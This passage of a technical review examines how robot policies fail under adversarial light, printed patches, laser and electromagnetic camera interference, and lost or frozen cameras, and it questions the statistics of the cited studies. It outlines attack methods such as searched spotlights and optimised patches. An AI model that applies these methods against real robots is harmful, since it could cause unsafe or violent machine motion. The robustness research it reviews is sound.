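
Episode lengths give some idea of how SPOC failed. Under the constant brightness found by search, the average episode grew by only 16 steps. If the newly failed episodes account for all of this growth, each became about 50 steps longer, so SPOC probably stopped in the wrong place more often than it wandered until time ran out. With timed switching, the same calculation gives about 230 extra steps per failure, which looks more like wandering.

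On the task of visiting every room, timed switching made 75% of FLaRe's successful episodes fail. The average episode also became slightly shorter, falling from 196 steps to 188, possibly because FLaRe declared the tour finished too early.

### Real harm or more chances to fail

The brightness search runs an episode repeatedly and stops at the first failure, while the random baseline runs each episode once, at one brightness. Li and colleagues don't report a control with the same number of tries or state the maximum number of rounds.

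A few random tries might cause as many failures as the search. If each random brightness independently caused 23% of SPOC's successful episodes to fail, four tries would make 65% fail, compared with 60% for the search. For FLaRe, five tries would make 48% fail, compared with 47%. The other tasks would need between three and seven tries, except for SPOC on Fetch, where every episode failed under the search. The search makes two tries per round, so it would make this many in two to four rounds. Failures cluster in hard episodes, so the number of random tries needed is probably higher, but the gap between 23% and 60% is weak evidence that the search finds especially harmful light.

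SPOC's results also vary when the light stays the same. A failure rate of 23.23% fits 23 failures out of 99 clean successes, and 60.38% fits 64 out of 106. Both tests used the same 200 episodes, so the number of clean successes must have changed between sets of runs. Ten published percentages for this task imply between 99 and 106 clean successes, with a variance of 7.4.

If chance alone caused this variation, the variance is also the expected number of episodes that succeed in one clean run and fail in the next. That is about 7% of the successes. Its effect on a search with, say, 20 tries depends on how the risk is distributed:

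- If about 30 episodes are coin tosses and the outcome of all the others is certain, luck ruins about 15% of the clean successes.
- If every episode that SPOC can complete has the same 7% risk of failure, luck ruins 77%.

Luck could therefore explain a small part of the 60% or all of it.

Two variations that Li and colleagues tested make it more plausible that luck contributed a lot. When they reduced the brightness step to 0.01, on a scale where they tested values up to 2, the search still turned 51% to 54% of SPOC's successes into failures. At that step size, a change of 0.3 takes at least 30 rounds, or 60 runs, so SPOC either failed in almost normal light or had dozens of chances to fail. They also tried scoring only the final distance, or weighting all steps equally. For FLaRe, the choice of score changed the attack success rate by at most 4.4 percentage points, so the search did almost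 as well with cruder guidance.

Brightness does seem to have some effect of its own. Before designing the attack, Li and colleagues ran SPOC on the 200 episodes at 21 brightness levels from 0 to 2. The success rate rose and fell irregularly, with a gap of almost ten percentage points between the best and worst levels. Given the variation estimated above, chance alone would produce a gap of about five points across 21 levels.

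But SPOC's total success changed little from one brightness level to another, even though a random level made 23 of 99 successful episodes fail. If the total fell by ten episodes, for example, 13 others must have changed from failure to success. Brightness seems to affect which episodes succeed more than how many, and the attack success rate counts only those that change from success to failure. Counting the episodes in which SPOC failed at least once across the same 21 sets of runs could supply the missing control.

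### What switching adds

The evidence that switching the lamp does real harm is stronger. For SPOC on Fetch, where the brightness search had already made every episode fail, the average length with switching is identical to two decimal places. Li and colleagues apparently used switching only on episodes that had survived the search. Their percentages then give these counts:

| Agent and task | Survived the brightness search | Failed with random switching | Failed with timed switching |
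|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC, find an object | 42 of 106 | 27 | 38 |
| SPOC, visit every room | 39 of 82 | 14 | 15 |
| FLaRe, find an object | 87 of 165 | 1 | 9 |
| FLaRe, Fetch | 34 of 109 | 6 | 27 |
| FLaRe, visit every room | 54 of 127 | 16 | 22 |
| Total | 256 | 64 | 111 |

SPOC completed 42 episodes at every constant brightness in the search. Random switching then made 27 of them fail, which is hard to attribute to luck. Over all five rows, random switching accounts for 64 of the 111 failures, so changing light causes many of the failures even when nobody chooses the timing. It takes many changes, however, since only 5 of SPOC's 42 episodes failed with at most three timed switches per episode.

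Both agents sample their actions, so the advantage of timed over random switching may be partly due to chance. If the simulator carries out the same action it drew while looking ahead, the attacker can pick the worse of two draws at every step. That would turn the agent away from its goal even if the light had no effect. Li and colleagues do not make clear whether the agent draws again after the attacker chooses. As a control, the attacker could choose between two draws made under the same light.

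A real camera might also compensate for much of a steady change in brightness. *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026) reports a test with a real arm and two ordinary USB cameras, in which the images barely darkened when the room light fell to about one eleventh of its original level. A sudden change could still disturb the image until the camera adjusts.

### Searched light on robot arms

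If testers keep the chosen light setting and run the robot again, chance failures during the search don't affect the final result. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) used this method in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, with a simulated spotlight over the LIBERO tabletop. Their black-box search adjusted the light's colour, intensity, height and beam width over 300 trials. For each task suite, they then used one setting for all 500 test episodes. In the random condition, every episode had a new spotlight setting. The table gives success rates for SmolVLA, including a version trained on images with strongly altered colours.

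| Suite and training | Normal light | Random spotlight | Searched spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, ordinary training | 81.2% | 15.4% | 0% |
| Object, ordinary training | 89.4% | 7.8% | 0% |
| Long, ordinary training | 58.4% | 22.4% | 0% |
| Spatial, altered colours | 79.4% | 77.4% | 78.8% |
| Object, altered colours | 89.8% | 91.6% | 93.2% |
| Long, altered colours | 50.2% | 49.2% | 47.2% |

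With ordinary training, SmolVLA failed in all 1,500 episodes under the lights found by the search, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But random spotlights had already removed 62% to 91% of its successes, leaving the search little room to lower the success rate further. The robot's path gives a clearer comparison because deviations can keep growing after the success rate reaches zero. In episodes that newly failed, the gripper strayed from its normal path by an average of 12 to 19 cm under random lights and 22 to 36 cm under searched ones, though the search was designed to produce large deviations as well as failures.

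For the model trained on altered colours, light chosen by search to cause failure was no worse than random light, apart from differences that could easily be chance. The spotlights must therefore have left enough information in the image to do the task. If both models were tested under the same searched light, one of them could still do the task. If Watanabe and colleagues searched again for the second model, they found no light in the permitted range that hid what the robot needed to see. SmolVLA's failure therefore came from its training, though the model that kept working had learned largely to ignore colour.

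They also tested OpenVLA, whose success rate fell from 84.0% to 1.6% on the Spatial suite, from 64.8% to 11.2% on Object and from 54.8% to 10.4% on Long. They give no results for OpenVLA under random spotlights, so this test can't show how much of the drop came from the search.

In *Eva-VLA*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) compared random settings with settings found by search on four VLA models. Their simulated light is a bright patch that fades outwards in a bell shape, with adjustable position, width and intensity. They excluded settings that simply over- or underexposed the image. In a separate test, they put ordinary pictures such as barcodes on the table and adjusted only their position. The table gives average failure rates over four LIBERO suites.

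| Model | Clean | Random light | Searched light | Picture, random place | Picture, searched place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.5% | 38% | 63% | 33% | 71% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 26% | 48% | 21% | 56% |
| UniVLA | 7.3% | 12.5% | 34.5% | 14.3% | 63.8% |
| π0.5 | 4% | 5% | 12% | 12% | 46% |

The search tried 500 settings over 50 rounds, drawing each new set of ten from the region that had done the most harm. The random condition used unguided draws without selecting the worst of 500, so the number of tries was again unequal.

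A further test suggests that the search found positions that cause failure repeatedly, rather than ones where the robot had failed by chance. When Liu and colleagues sampled positions for the picture from the region the search had found, π0.5 failed 75% of the time on the Spatial suite. When they made the region ten times as wide, the failure rate dropped to 17%, the same as for random positions.

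Searching increased failures by 7 to 25 points for light and by 34 to nearly 50 points for pictures. The light had four adjustable numbers and the pictures only two, so the size of the search space doesn't predict the gain here, although it matters a lot in the linear model. The gain may be larger for pictures because one in the right place can interfere with the policy's view of the object or the gripper, while a soft patch of light leaves their outlines visible. π0.5 resisted the light even after 500 tries. SmolVLA failed completely under the spotlight, but Watanabe and colleagues also allowed strong colours, so the two results don't conflict.

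### Lasers, projectors and shadows against classifiers

Researchers used light to fool image classifiers before they tried it on VLA robots. A laser adds a bright spot or stripe, and the attacker searches over properties such as position, angle, width and colour. A projector can cast a detailed pattern on an object, though the pattern is weak on dark surfaces and in daylight. The outline of a shadow can create an edge that the classifier mistakes for part of the object. All three can change the classifier's label without anyone touching the camera or the object.

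Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023) reviewed 94 attacks that used physical objects or light in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*. The attacks targeted systems including classifiers for objects and traffic signs, detectors of people and vehicles, face recognition, and networks that estimate depth or motion. These systems produce a label, an outline or a measurement. None of the survey's task categories covers a robot's choice of action, so even the driving-related attacks mostly show that a network got a sign or a distance wrong, not that a car steered wrongly.

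Tests of lasers and projectors on robot arms came later than tests on image classifiers, probably in part because each trial takes longer. A classifier labels a photograph in a fraction of a second, so an attacker can quickly try thousands of lights. Watanabe and colleagues needed between 4 and 14 hours on one graphics processor to find a spotlight for a single LIBERO suite, because every trial required running whole episodes.

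### Patches on objects in navigation

The closest evidence on changes confined to one part of the scene comes from tests of printed or pasted patterns. Unlike glare, a pattern can darken pixels as well as brighten them. An attacker can also adjust tens of thousands of colour values in a pattern, but only a handful of settings on a lamp. The results for patches therefore can't be carried over to ordinary light spots.

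Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents*, described their work as the first study of adversarial attacks on embodied agents. The agents moved through simulated houses to answer questions such as which room contains a chessboard. The attack first estimated which of the agent's earlier views most influenced its answer, then changed the texture and shape of objects in those views. The object in the question didn't have to change. In one example, changing a sofa and a laptop made the agent name the wrong room.

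Chen, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation*, put a partly transparent patch on the object that the robot had to find. The robot's navigation system uses a separate network to detect objects. They had full access to this detector and used its gradients to find a pattern that kept it from detecting the object from many viewpoints.

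The detector missed a television from 19% of viewpoints without a patch, 30% with a patch of random texture, and 98% with the final patch. Chen and colleagues describe this as a test on 100 viewpoints that they had not used to optimise the patch, but the percentages fit a total of 121 viewpoints, so they probably include the 20 used in the optimisation. This makes almost no difference, because even if the detector missed the television from all 20, it also missed it from 98% of the others.

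The robot still reached the television in 60% of episodes, even though the patch hid it in almost every image in the detector test. This may be because the robot sees the television from many places as it moves and needs to recognise it from only a few of them. Another possible reason is that the navigation simulator couldn't render transparent materials, so the patch didn't look the same there as in the detector test.

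With the patches in place, average navigation success across six kinds of object fell from 94.9% to 72.5%. The patch on the bed made no difference. These averages come from few episodes: the results for the toilet, for example, are consistent with a drop from 13 to 9 successes in 16 episodes. Chen and colleagues tested a random texture only on the detector, so the navigation results don't separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering the object.

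### One pattern for several models

Attacks on VLA models can target the robot's movements directly, because a single network produces them from the image. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026), Yang, Liu and colleagues looked for one pattern that would disrupt two models, π0 and RDT, on 13 simulated two-armed tasks. RDT produces movements by gradually removing noise from random numbers. The team put the pattern on a ball with a radius of 3 cm, which appeared at a random place in the workspace.

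In simplified form, the pattern $P$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,0.45\,F(P) + 0.30\,D(P) + 0.20\,S(P) - 0.05\,R(P)\,\big].$$

Here $F$ is 1 if a task that succeeded without the ball fails with it, $D$ is the deviation from the normal path, with more weight on later steps, and $S$ measures how sharply the movement changes direction. $R$ penalises extreme colour values and abrupt changes in the pattern. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the models, the tasks and random changes in the ball's appearance. Yang and colleagues print the $D$ and $F$ terms with the opposite sign, which would make their algorithm protect the robot, but their description makes clear that they intend to cause failure.

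The black-box search improved the pattern by changing all its colour values slightly at random, running the robot with that change and with its opposite, and moving the pattern towards the more harmful version. The method also required a simulator and a record of the normal path. The optimisation took about a week.

The ball cut average success on a clear table by about half, from 60% to 27% for RDT and from 77% to 37% for π0. With clutter and random lighting, success fell almost to zero, from 33% to 2% for RDT and from 36% to 2% for π0. (These are averages of the published task results, and they differ from the printed averages by up to 2.4 points.)

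A ball with a plain surface might also distract the policy or block the arm, but Yang and colleagues did not test one. One of their comparisons gives a rough idea of this effect. When they optimised the pattern only for sharp changes of direction, success fell by 8 to 12 points, compared with 31 to 40 points for the full objective. Unless that pattern was less disruptive than a plain surface, the presence of a ball explains at most about a third of the loss in success. The loss shrank to between 14 and 19 points when only one of the three cameras could see the ball.

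Yang and colleagues call their pattern universal because it works on both models and all 13 tasks. But they optimised it on both models, so these results don't show how it would affect a third model. They instead tested transfer from simulation to a real robot, where a printed copy kept about four fifths of the pattern's effect.

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) write in *When Robots Obey the Patch* that most earlier patches fit one model too closely and fail when the attacker doesn't know which model the robot uses. To avoid this, they optimised the patch against image features that different models share, and they report that it transferred to other models, tasks and viewpoints.

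The patch in *VLA-Hijack* (2026) draws the network's attention away from the image of the robot's own arm and towards the patch. The attack could plausibly transfer between architectures, because policies that steer an arm by camera often rely on seeing where the arm is. That reliance would also fit Yan and colleagues' result, in which an optimised patch on the arm made OpenVLA fail in every episode.

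## Experiments that switch cameras off

Patches and black lines leave part of the image intact, but a policy that loses a whole camera must rely on its other sensors or on memory. If the camera fails before the first step, the policy has no earlier images from it to use. If it fails midway, the policy has earlier images, but they gradually go out of date. If it flickers, the policy gets new images between dropouts.

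### Sensor Dropout

A policy trained with several sensors may come to depend on all of them, so that one failure stops the robot. *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation* (Liu, Siravuru and colleagues, 2017) introduced Sensor Dropout to prevent this. The method switches off whole sensors during training, whereas ordinary dropout switches off random units inside the network.

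A policy learned to drive alone around the tracks of TORCS, a racing game. Its inputs came from a colour camera, a laser scanner that measures distances, and a set of ten numbers describing the car's speed, its wheels and engine, and its position and heading relative to the middle of the track. These three inputs can be on or off in eight combinations. Training chose with equal probability among the seven that leave at least one input on, so each input was available four sevenths of the time.

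Hiding a sensor also shrinks the total input to the next layer of the network. To compensate, the method multiplies the remaining features by

$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_i K_i}{\sum_i \delta_i K_i},$$

where $K_i$ is the number of features from sensor $i$ and $\delta_i$ is 1 if the sensor is on and 0 if it is off. The images supplied 87.9% of the features, so without them the others grow by a factor of about 8.3.

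The seven combinations act like seven policies that share one network, and the car could jerk when a failure switches it from one to another. Liu and colleagues therefore added a second loss:

$$L_{\text{aux}} = \lambda \sum_i \big(\mu_{c}(s_i) - \tilde\mu_{c^*}(s_i)\big)^2.$$

Here $\mu_c(s_i)$ is the action under sensor combination $c$ in situation $s_i$, and $\tilde\mu_{c^*}(s_i)$ is the action under the combination that currently has the highest expected reward. The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly training penalizes the difference between the two. With the learning algorithm DDPG, Sensor Dropout alone cut the variance in steering across combinations from 0.333 to 0.030, and the extra loss barely changed it. With NAF, Sensor Dropout alone cut the variance only from 0.118 to 0.082, and adding the extra loss reduced it to 0.014.

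Policies trained without dropout or with ordinary dropout did much worse when they lost the camera. The policy trained with Sensor Dropout could still drive with both the camera and the laser blocked, though the ten numbers still included the car's offset from the middle of the track. The test also assumed that the car had already detected the failure and rescaled the other sensors, which a frozen image could easily prevent.

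Liu and colleagues also report that performance fell by 9.8% with Sensor Dropout and by 51.7% without it, but these figures are for Gaussian noise, not for lost sensors. The policy that lost 51.7% was also a different design, which chose between three separately trained single-sensor policies. (Hiding cameras in training may help against other faults too: in *La-JEPA* (2026), a policy trained with either camera hidden did better under the blur and fog of *LIBERO-Plus* than one trained with only the wrist camera hidden.)

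### Black and frozen cameras on robot arms

An outdated image can do more harm than no image. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) tested two VLA models, π0.5 and GR00T, on LIBERO with one colour camera watching the scene and another on the wrist. They either made one camera's image black or kept repeating the frame from the moment of the fault. When the fault was present from the start, π0.5 succeeded 29% of the time and GR00T 52% with a black scene image, but both succeeded less than 10% of the time with a frozen one. With a black wrist image, the rates were 13% and 12%, and with a frozen one they were below 4%.

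A more detailed test compared faults present from the start of the episode with faults that began after the gripper closed. On clean images, both models succeeded at least 95% of the time.

| Fault | π0.5, from the start | π0.5, after gripping | GR00T, from the start | GR00T, after gripping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene camera black | 23% | 66% | 45% | 73% |
| Scene camera frozen | 3% | 7% | 7% | 9% |
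| Wrist camera black | 21% | 77% | 8% | 58% |
| Wrist camera frozen | 0% | 69% | 0% | 26% |

Once it had gripped an object, π0.5 coped with a frozen wrist camera but not with a frozen scene camera. This may be because the wrist camera moves with the gripper, so a held object stays in almost the same place in its image and the old frame remains partly correct. The frozen scene camera keeps showing the arm where it picked the object up, even after the arm has moved.

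Freezing a camera's image also changes behaviour gradually. For the first 20 steps after the wrist camera froze, the commands pointed almost exactly where they would have with clean images. By steps 50 to 79, the two directions were almost unrelated. This is probably because the arm never gets closer to the target in the frozen image, so the policy keeps outputting commands to move towards it.

The resulting motion can be violent. When GR00T's wrist camera froze at the start, at least one joint exceeded its speed limit in 82% of episodes, compared with 3% when the image was black. π0.5 displaced other objects by more than 2 cm in 43% of episodes with a frozen wrist camera and in 5% with a black one. A contact force stayed above 100 newtons for at least five steps in 36% of the frozen episodes and in none of the black ones. Most of this difference is not visible in the success rates, which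 were 0% with the frozen camera and 21% with the black one.

A black image from the wrist camera was worse for keeping hold of an object. When the camera failed after the robot had gripped the object, π0.5 dropped it in 4% of episodes and GR00T in 7%. Both policies also received proprioception, the robot's measurements of its own state, such as its joint angles. Versions trained without proprioception dropped the object in 29% of episodes for π0.5 and 43% for GR00T. Proprioception can partly replace a view of the robot's own hand, but it contains no information about where the bowl is.

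Ten trials per condition on a real WidowX arm gave a similar ranking. π0.5 put a block in a bowl ten times out of ten with both cameras working, nine with a black scene camera, five with a frozen one, and never when the wrist camera was black or frozen. Without proprioception, it also failed every time the scene camera was black or frozen.

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models*, removed cameras without substituting black or frozen images. They first ran each policy on 900 simulated kitchen scenes with all its cameras. They then reran each scene the policy had solved, using the same starting state and random seed, and permanently removed one or more cameras after 30%, 45% or 60% of the time the policy had needed in the first run. Reusing the seed removes most of the chance failures that complicate the searched-lamp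 results.

One experiment showed that losing the single wrist camera can do more harm than losing both cameras that watch the whole scene, so the number of working cameras is a poor guide to what a robot can still do. The test was easier than a real failure might be, because the policy immediately received notice of which camera was missing and the rest of the current action chunk was cancelled. A real robot might carry on for a while before its software detected the fault.

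Training influences which camera matters most. *See What Matters* (2026) removed the fixed camera in LIBERO, by replacing its image with a black one or by excluding its tokens from the network. The baseline policy did poorly, which the paper attributes to over-reliance on the fixed view. A version that kept only selected parts of each image did much better with the wrist camera alone.

### A drone that turns its working camera to the goal

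In *Sensor-Layout-Agnostic Navigation via Geometric Observation Canonicalization*, Rehberg and Alexis (2026) trained a drone policy that works with different numbers and arrangements of depth cameras. A depth camera measures the distance to whatever each pixel shows. Software combines the readings into one map of distances in all directions around the drone, with a mask that is 1 where a camera has measured and 0 elsewhere. When a camera fails, its readings disappear and its part of the mask becomes 0. The policy then receives the same kind of input as it would on a drone built with fewer cameras.

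Training changed the number and placement of the cameras between flights, and the description mentions no losses during a flight. In the simulated test, one camera failed at a random time:

| Cameras | Success, no loss | Success, one lost | Collisions, no loss | Collisions, one lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

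Drones that had a single camera from the start succeeded in 78% of flights and collided in 13%. Drones that lost one of two cameras therefore did slightly worse than those that started with one, while drones that lost one of four did about as well as those that started with three. Most of the harm seems to come from seeing less, and little from the sudden change. Losing one of two cameras also raised the share of flights that ran out of time from 4% to 11%, which accounts for about half of the new failures.

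In a real flight, Rehberg and Alexis switched off one camera and simultaneously switched on another facing the opposite way. The drone stopped, turned about 180 degrees until the working camera faced the goal, and flew on. Training encouraged this because the reward was higher for moving in directions that a camera had measured. The drone also received the direction of the goal throughout, and radar supplied its speed, so it didn't need a camera to stop or turn. This single demonstration shows that the manoeuvre is possible, but not how often it works.

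The policy with the mask succeeded in 88% of flights when training also made the network reconstruct the distances and the mask from its internal features. Without the reconstruction, it succeeded in 66%, below the 76% for a version with neither, so the mask alone doesn't explain the policy's success.

These results apply only partly to colour cameras. Two depth cameras that see the same wall both measure distance, so a change of coordinates makes their readings interchangeable. The robot arm experiments showed that colour views from the wrist and from across the room are not interchangeable in this way. A robot with colour cameras could still use a mask and learn to stop and turn, but it would have to judge distances from the remaining picture.

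### Blinded eyes, blackouts and flicker

In *Fly Whiskers Meet LiDAR*, Mahzarnia and Jamshidi (2026) simulated an agent resembling a wheeled robot, with a left camera, a right camera and a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measured distances in 32 directions. The agent's network copies the wiring of a fruit fly's brain, and the laser readings enter through neurons that serve the bristles on a fly's head. They compared this network with two standard image networks, EfficientNet and MobileNet, and with SmallWorld, an artificially wired control. They tested every model on the same 500 random arrangements of obstacles and goals. Only EfficientNet and MobileNet had been trained with camera and LiDAR inputs hidden.

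The table gives success rates. The LiDAR works in every column except the last.

| Model | Dropout training | Both eyes | Left eye off | Right eye off | Both eyes off | Both eyes and LiDAR off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly network | No | 96.6% | 73.4% | 91.6% | 64.6% | 45.2% |
| EfficientNet | Yes | 85.2% | 59.2% | 66.0% | 44.6% | 36.0% |
| MobileNet | Yes | 86.6% | 85.4% | 62.6% | 56.6% | 41.2% |
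| SmallWorld | No | 88.8% | 71.0% | 62.4% | 53.0% | 36.2% |

Without cameras or LiDAR, the models reached the goal in 36% to 45% of episodes, because they received its direction and could detect collisions. Adding LiDAR raised the success rate by 9 to 19 percentage points. This made up for only part of the loss of the cameras, even though the simulated LiDAR had no noise or delay.

The fly network had the highest success in darkness, but it also did best with both eyes working. Its relative robustness to losing both eyes was 67%, compared with 65% for MobileNet, 60% for SmallWorld and 52% for EfficientNet. The two models with dropout training don't stand out, but the networks differ in so many other ways that this is weak evidence about the effect of dropout training.

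The fly network's score fell 23 points when it lost its left eye and 5 points when it lost its right. MobileNet's score fell 1 point without the left eye and 24 without the right. Mahzarnia and Jamshidi could not explain the asymmetry and trained each model only once, so it may be due to chance in training. Testing a model with only one camera of a pair disabled can be very misleading about what happens when the other fails.

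They then left the LiDAR on and blacked out both eyes at different times, until the end of the episode. The fly network succeeded in 65.2% of 250 episodes when the blackout began immediately, 72.4% when it began at 2 seconds, 83.6% at 4 seconds and 87.6% at 6 seconds. Memory of earlier views may have helped, but a later blackout also leaves less of the journey to complete. The published energy estimates imply that an average episode with both eyes working lasted about 6.6 seconds, so many robots had probably reached the goal or come close to it before the 6-second blackout. Erasing the network's memory when the blackout starts would separate the two effects.

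Flicker did much less harm than permanent darkness. When both eyes went dark for 1 second in every 4, the fly network succeeded in 93.6% of episodes and the best of the other models in 84.4%. With 2 seconds of darkness in every 4, the rates were 89.6% and 73.6%. This stronger flicker lowered the fly network's success rate by 7 percentage points, compared with 32 for permanent darkness. Its collisions rose more noticeably, from 2.3 per episode with full vision to 9.3 at the stronger flicker.

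When frames arrive too rarely, a robot may keep acting on the last image until a new one comes. *Experimental investigation of pose informed reinforcement learning for skid-steered visual navigation* (2025) reduced the rate of new images from 20 per second to 4, 2 and 1. The robot drove more slowly and drifted to the right of its path instead of the left, possibly because it turned too little at the first bend. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) tests robot arms with delayed and dropped frames on each camera separately.

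### Filling gaps from memory

A recurrent network carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next. In the simpler of two designs in *MEMBOT* (Noronha and Liang, 2025), the hidden state $h_t$ follows

$$h_t = \tanh(W_h h_{t-1} + W_o o_t + b),$$

where training sets the matrices $W_h$ and $W_o$ and the vector $b$. When the observation $o_t$ is missing, zeros take its place, and the new state depends only on the previous one. Suppose a gripper was 10 cm from a puck and approaching by 2 cm per step when the observations stopped. A well-trained memory could put the distance at 4 cm three steps later. If the arm really moved 1.8 cm per step, the estimate would be off by 0.6 cm, and the error would grow with every further step. It would be far larger if someone moved the puck.

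Noronha and Liang tested this on three Meta-World tasks, dropping each observation independently at random. The table compares a policy with the simpler memory to one with no memory.

| Task | Memory, all observations | Memory, half missing | No memory, all observations | No memory, half missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide a plate | 95% | 9% | 46.2% | 1.0% |
| Press a handle | 82% | 7% | 39.3% | 1.0% |
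| Close a drawer | 54% | 62% | 63.5% | 37.3% |

*MEMBOT* claims that its method keeps up to 80% of its best performance with half the observations missing, but on two of the three tasks it kept only about a tenth. It kept more on the third task, closing a drawer, perhaps because a robot can often do this by pushing in the usual direction.

If half the observations are missing at random, the average gap lasts only two steps, which a good memory should be able to bridge. The network may not have learned to do so, because Noronha and Liang describe varying the share of hidden observations during training but later list such training as future work. The observations were also lists of 39 numbers rather than images, so the experiment illustrates how memory can replace missing data but doesn't measure how well it replaces a camera.

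A robot can also keep its memory as a map. Zhang, Klemm and colleagues (2026), in *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding*, use depth cameras to build a height map of the ground around a walking robot. Each cell stores a height and a variance, which expresses how uncertain the height is. A new measurement with variance $\sigma_t^2$ replaces the old one, with variance $\sigma_{\text{old}}^2$, with probability

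$$p = \frac{1/\sigma_t^2}{1/\sigma_t^2 + 1/\sigma_{\text{old}}^2}.$$

A new measurement with half the variance of the stored one is therefore chosen over it two times out of three. The software discards a new measurement that is much less certain than the stored one, unless the new one is still fairly precise in absolute terms. As a result, the map keeps the height measured earlier when something blocks the view, and the robot can step on ground it no longer sees.

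In simulation, Zhang and colleagues removed more depth points than the 15% missing in training, and the four-legged ANYmal-D still walked as well as before. Several points usually fall into one map cell, and later frames can fill any that remain empty. Zhang and colleagues add that the resulting uncertainty makes the policy more cautious. Disabling the upper front camera did little harm on most terrain, but the robot struggled to climb high obstacles. The remaining camera may not have seen the tops of the obstacles in time, and the map can't supply heights that no camera has measured.

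Colour images don't give heights directly, so a memory for them has to preserve or predict appearance. Jiang and colleagues' MINT generates substitutes for missing colour views. For a lost wrist camera, it estimates how the picture moved between the last two frames and continues that motion. For lost scene cameras, it uses a world model, a network that predicts the images that should follow from the robot's actions. The world model also predicts the wrist view, which MINT compares with the real one. If the two differ too much, the policy continues without the generated images for the rest of the episode.

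MINT raised success after camera loss for both π0.5 and GR00T N1.5. GR00T N1.5 with MINT also did better than a version given the same amount of extra training with all cameras present. MINT both generates images and trains the policy with missing cameras, so this comparison doesn't show how much the generated images contributed.

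## Tests with disturbed cameras on real robots

Simulated tests use a formula to calculate how a fault changes the image, and the formula may be wrong. On a real robot, testers can disturb the camera itself so that it produces the damaged image. These trials are slow, so most studies run only ten for each task and condition.

### *Phantom Menace* in simulation

The most extensive hardware study is *Phantom Menace*, which Lu and colleagues published at AAAI 2026. Their "Real-Sim-Real" method is to record a disturbance with a real camera, simulate it on many tasks, then repeat it on a real robot. They recorded laser blinding and light projection themselves, but relied mainly on effects documented in earlier studies for the other camera disturbances.

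Lu and colleagues tested six camera disturbances. Three add light to the image through laser blinding, projected images, or coloured stripes from a flickering laser. Two use electromagnetic interference to lose or scramble data, which produces truncated frames or purple stripes. The sixth blurs the image by misleading the camera's stabiliser. They did not test Gaussian noise because they study attackers who can send signals to a sensor but can't alter the digital image.

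They ran OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0-fast (a version of π0 that outputs movements as tokens) on four LIBERO suites. The table gives the average success rate over the suites at weak, medium and strong settings.

| Disturbance | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 97.1% | 94.2% | 85.5% |
| Laser blinding | 74 / 53 / 0% | 97 / 95 / 48% | 93 / 92 / 53% | 88 / 84 / 61% |
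| Light projection | 72 / 42 / 39% | 97 / 96 / 93% | 92 / 91 / 91% | 86 / 85 / 84% |
| Laser stripes | 52 / 24 / 6% | 95 / 90 / 83% | 93 / 90 / 76% | 84 / 79 / 78% |
| Purple stripes | 59 / 43 / 46% | 96 / 96 / 96% | 92 / 92 / 93% | 86 / 84 / 84% |
| Truncated frames | 18 / 4 / 2% | 88 / 75 / 66% | 90 / 84 / 76% | 84 / 81 / 76% |

The clean averages for the first three models match those in *LIBERO-Plus* to a tenth of a point. Both papers probably copied them from the models' original publications, so a difference of two or three points from the clean row means little.

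Success rates differed greatly between suites, which the averages don't show. Under strong laser blinding, OpenVLA's success rate fell to 0% on all four suites, while π0 still completed 24% of the long tasks and 78% of the Object tasks. OpenVLA-OFT completed 88% of the Spatial tasks but only 6% of the Object tasks. Strong light projection hardly affected π0, which succeeded in 77% to 98% of episodes, depending on the suite.

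According to Lu and colleagues, projected images and stripes distract the policy but have a mild effect because the main objects usually remain visible. The simulated purple stripes, for example, replace the colours within each stripe but keep most outlines.

Truncation moves objects to the wrong place in the image. At the strongest setting, the software deletes the rows between 30% and 60% of the image height, moves everything below them up, and fills the gap at the bottom with a copy of the last rows. An object four fifths of the way down the picture then appears halfway down. OpenVLA, which uses a single camera, fell to 18% even at the weakest setting, where the shift is only a tenth of the height. Lu and colleagues attribute the other models' better results partly to their extra cameras. They also suggest that π0 and π0-fast may have memorised which movements go with which scene and instruction.

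### The same disturbances on a real arm

For the physical test, Lu and colleagues used a Franka arm with one camera facing the table and another on the gripper. They trained all four models further on one hour of recorded movements for a single task, picking up and placing a block. The results table gives the number of successes in ten trials.

| Disturbance | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-fast |
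|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Laser blinding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Light projection | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Laser stripes | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Purple stripes | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Truncated frames | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lu and colleagues see "strong alignment" between these results and the simulation. In both, all these disturbances can harm VLA models, and π0 copes better with purple stripes than with laser blinding. But the two differ sharply in how much harm each disturbance does. At the strong simulated setting, π0 succeeded at least 77% of the time on every suite under light projection, but only once in ten trials on the real arm. Under truncation at the same setting, it succeeded in 45% to 95% of simulated episodes, depending on the suite, and in none of the real ones. OpenVLA-OFT differed even more under strong purple stripes, succeeding at least 90% of the time on every simulated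 suite and never on the real arm.

The simulation was also a poor guide to which disturbance matters most. At the strong setting in simulation, light projection was one of the two mildest disturbances for π0, and truncation did much more harm. On the real arm, π0 failed almost every time under either disturbance.

### How much ten trials can show

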